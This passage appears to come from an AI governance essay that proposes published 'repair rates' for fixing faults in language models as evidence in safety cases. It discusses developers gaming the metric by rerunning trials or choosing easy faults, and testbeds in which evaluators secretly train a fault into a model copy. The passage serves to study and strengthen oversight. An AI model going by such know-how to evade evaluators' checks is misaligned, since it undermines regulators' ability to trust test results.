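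For those faults, the benefit of faster repair depends on how long they take to find. Suppose better editing cuts repair time from 14 days to 3. If the developer takes 60 days to notice the fault, users are exposed to it for 63 days instead of 74, only 15% less. If the developer notices it after one day, exposure falls from 15 days to 4, or by 73%. A repair claim is therefore worth much more to a developer that already has good monitoring.

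Publishing a repair rate would also let regulators compare developers, provided they all used the same kinds of fault and the same conditions for success. It would also give developers a reason to build models that are easier to correct. Training with a removable part can take about 5% more computing power, and few companies will do it if regulators and customers give them no credit for it.

A good repair rate could also lead a developer to release a doubtful model, expecting to fix any problems later. To prevent this, a regulator could refuse to let editability make up for a failed pre-release test. The repair claim would then cover only faults that remain after the model has met every other requirement.

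Developers could also manipulate the number. The simplest way would be to run the 300 trials several times and publish the best set. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance that a single set contains no failures is about 5%, but the chance that at least one of five sets contains none is about 22%. Choosing easy faults would work even better. An outside body could prevent both by choosing the faults itself and registering each set of trials in advance. Clymer and colleagues recommend similar outside checks for safety cases in general. Independent experts would write a "risk case" against the developer's argument, and auditors could revoke approval if new evidence undermined that argument.

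The objection that nobody can rehearse the repair of an unknown fault is harder to answer. The best approach may be what Clymer and colleagues call a testbed, a concrete problem that evaluators set to see whether a developer can solve it. Evaluators could secretly train a fault into a copy of the model, then time how long the developer takes to find and remove it. This would test diagnosis as well as editing, and the developer couldn't prepare for the particular fault. But Clymer and colleagues rate testbeds as only moderately strong evidence, because the test problem may not resemble the real one. A planted fault is probably easier to fix than a natural one, since Deeb and Roger found that facts added by fine-tuning were easier to remove than those learned in pre-training. For a completely new kind of fault, a safety case can rely only on the fallback part of the claim, because a developer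 can withdraw a hosted model without understanding what is wrong with it.

Some critics would go further and say that withdrawal, rollback or further training will usually fix a problem better than an edit. They may well be right, but a safety case doesn't need to specify the method. In the sample claim, the developer promises a corrected model within 72 hours, and a developer that can retrain in that time should get the same credit as one that edits the weights. Editability would then count as evidence for the promise whenever editing is the fastest method that passes the tests, and developers would have no reason to choose an edit over a safer remedy. This approach works only for models that the developer hosts.
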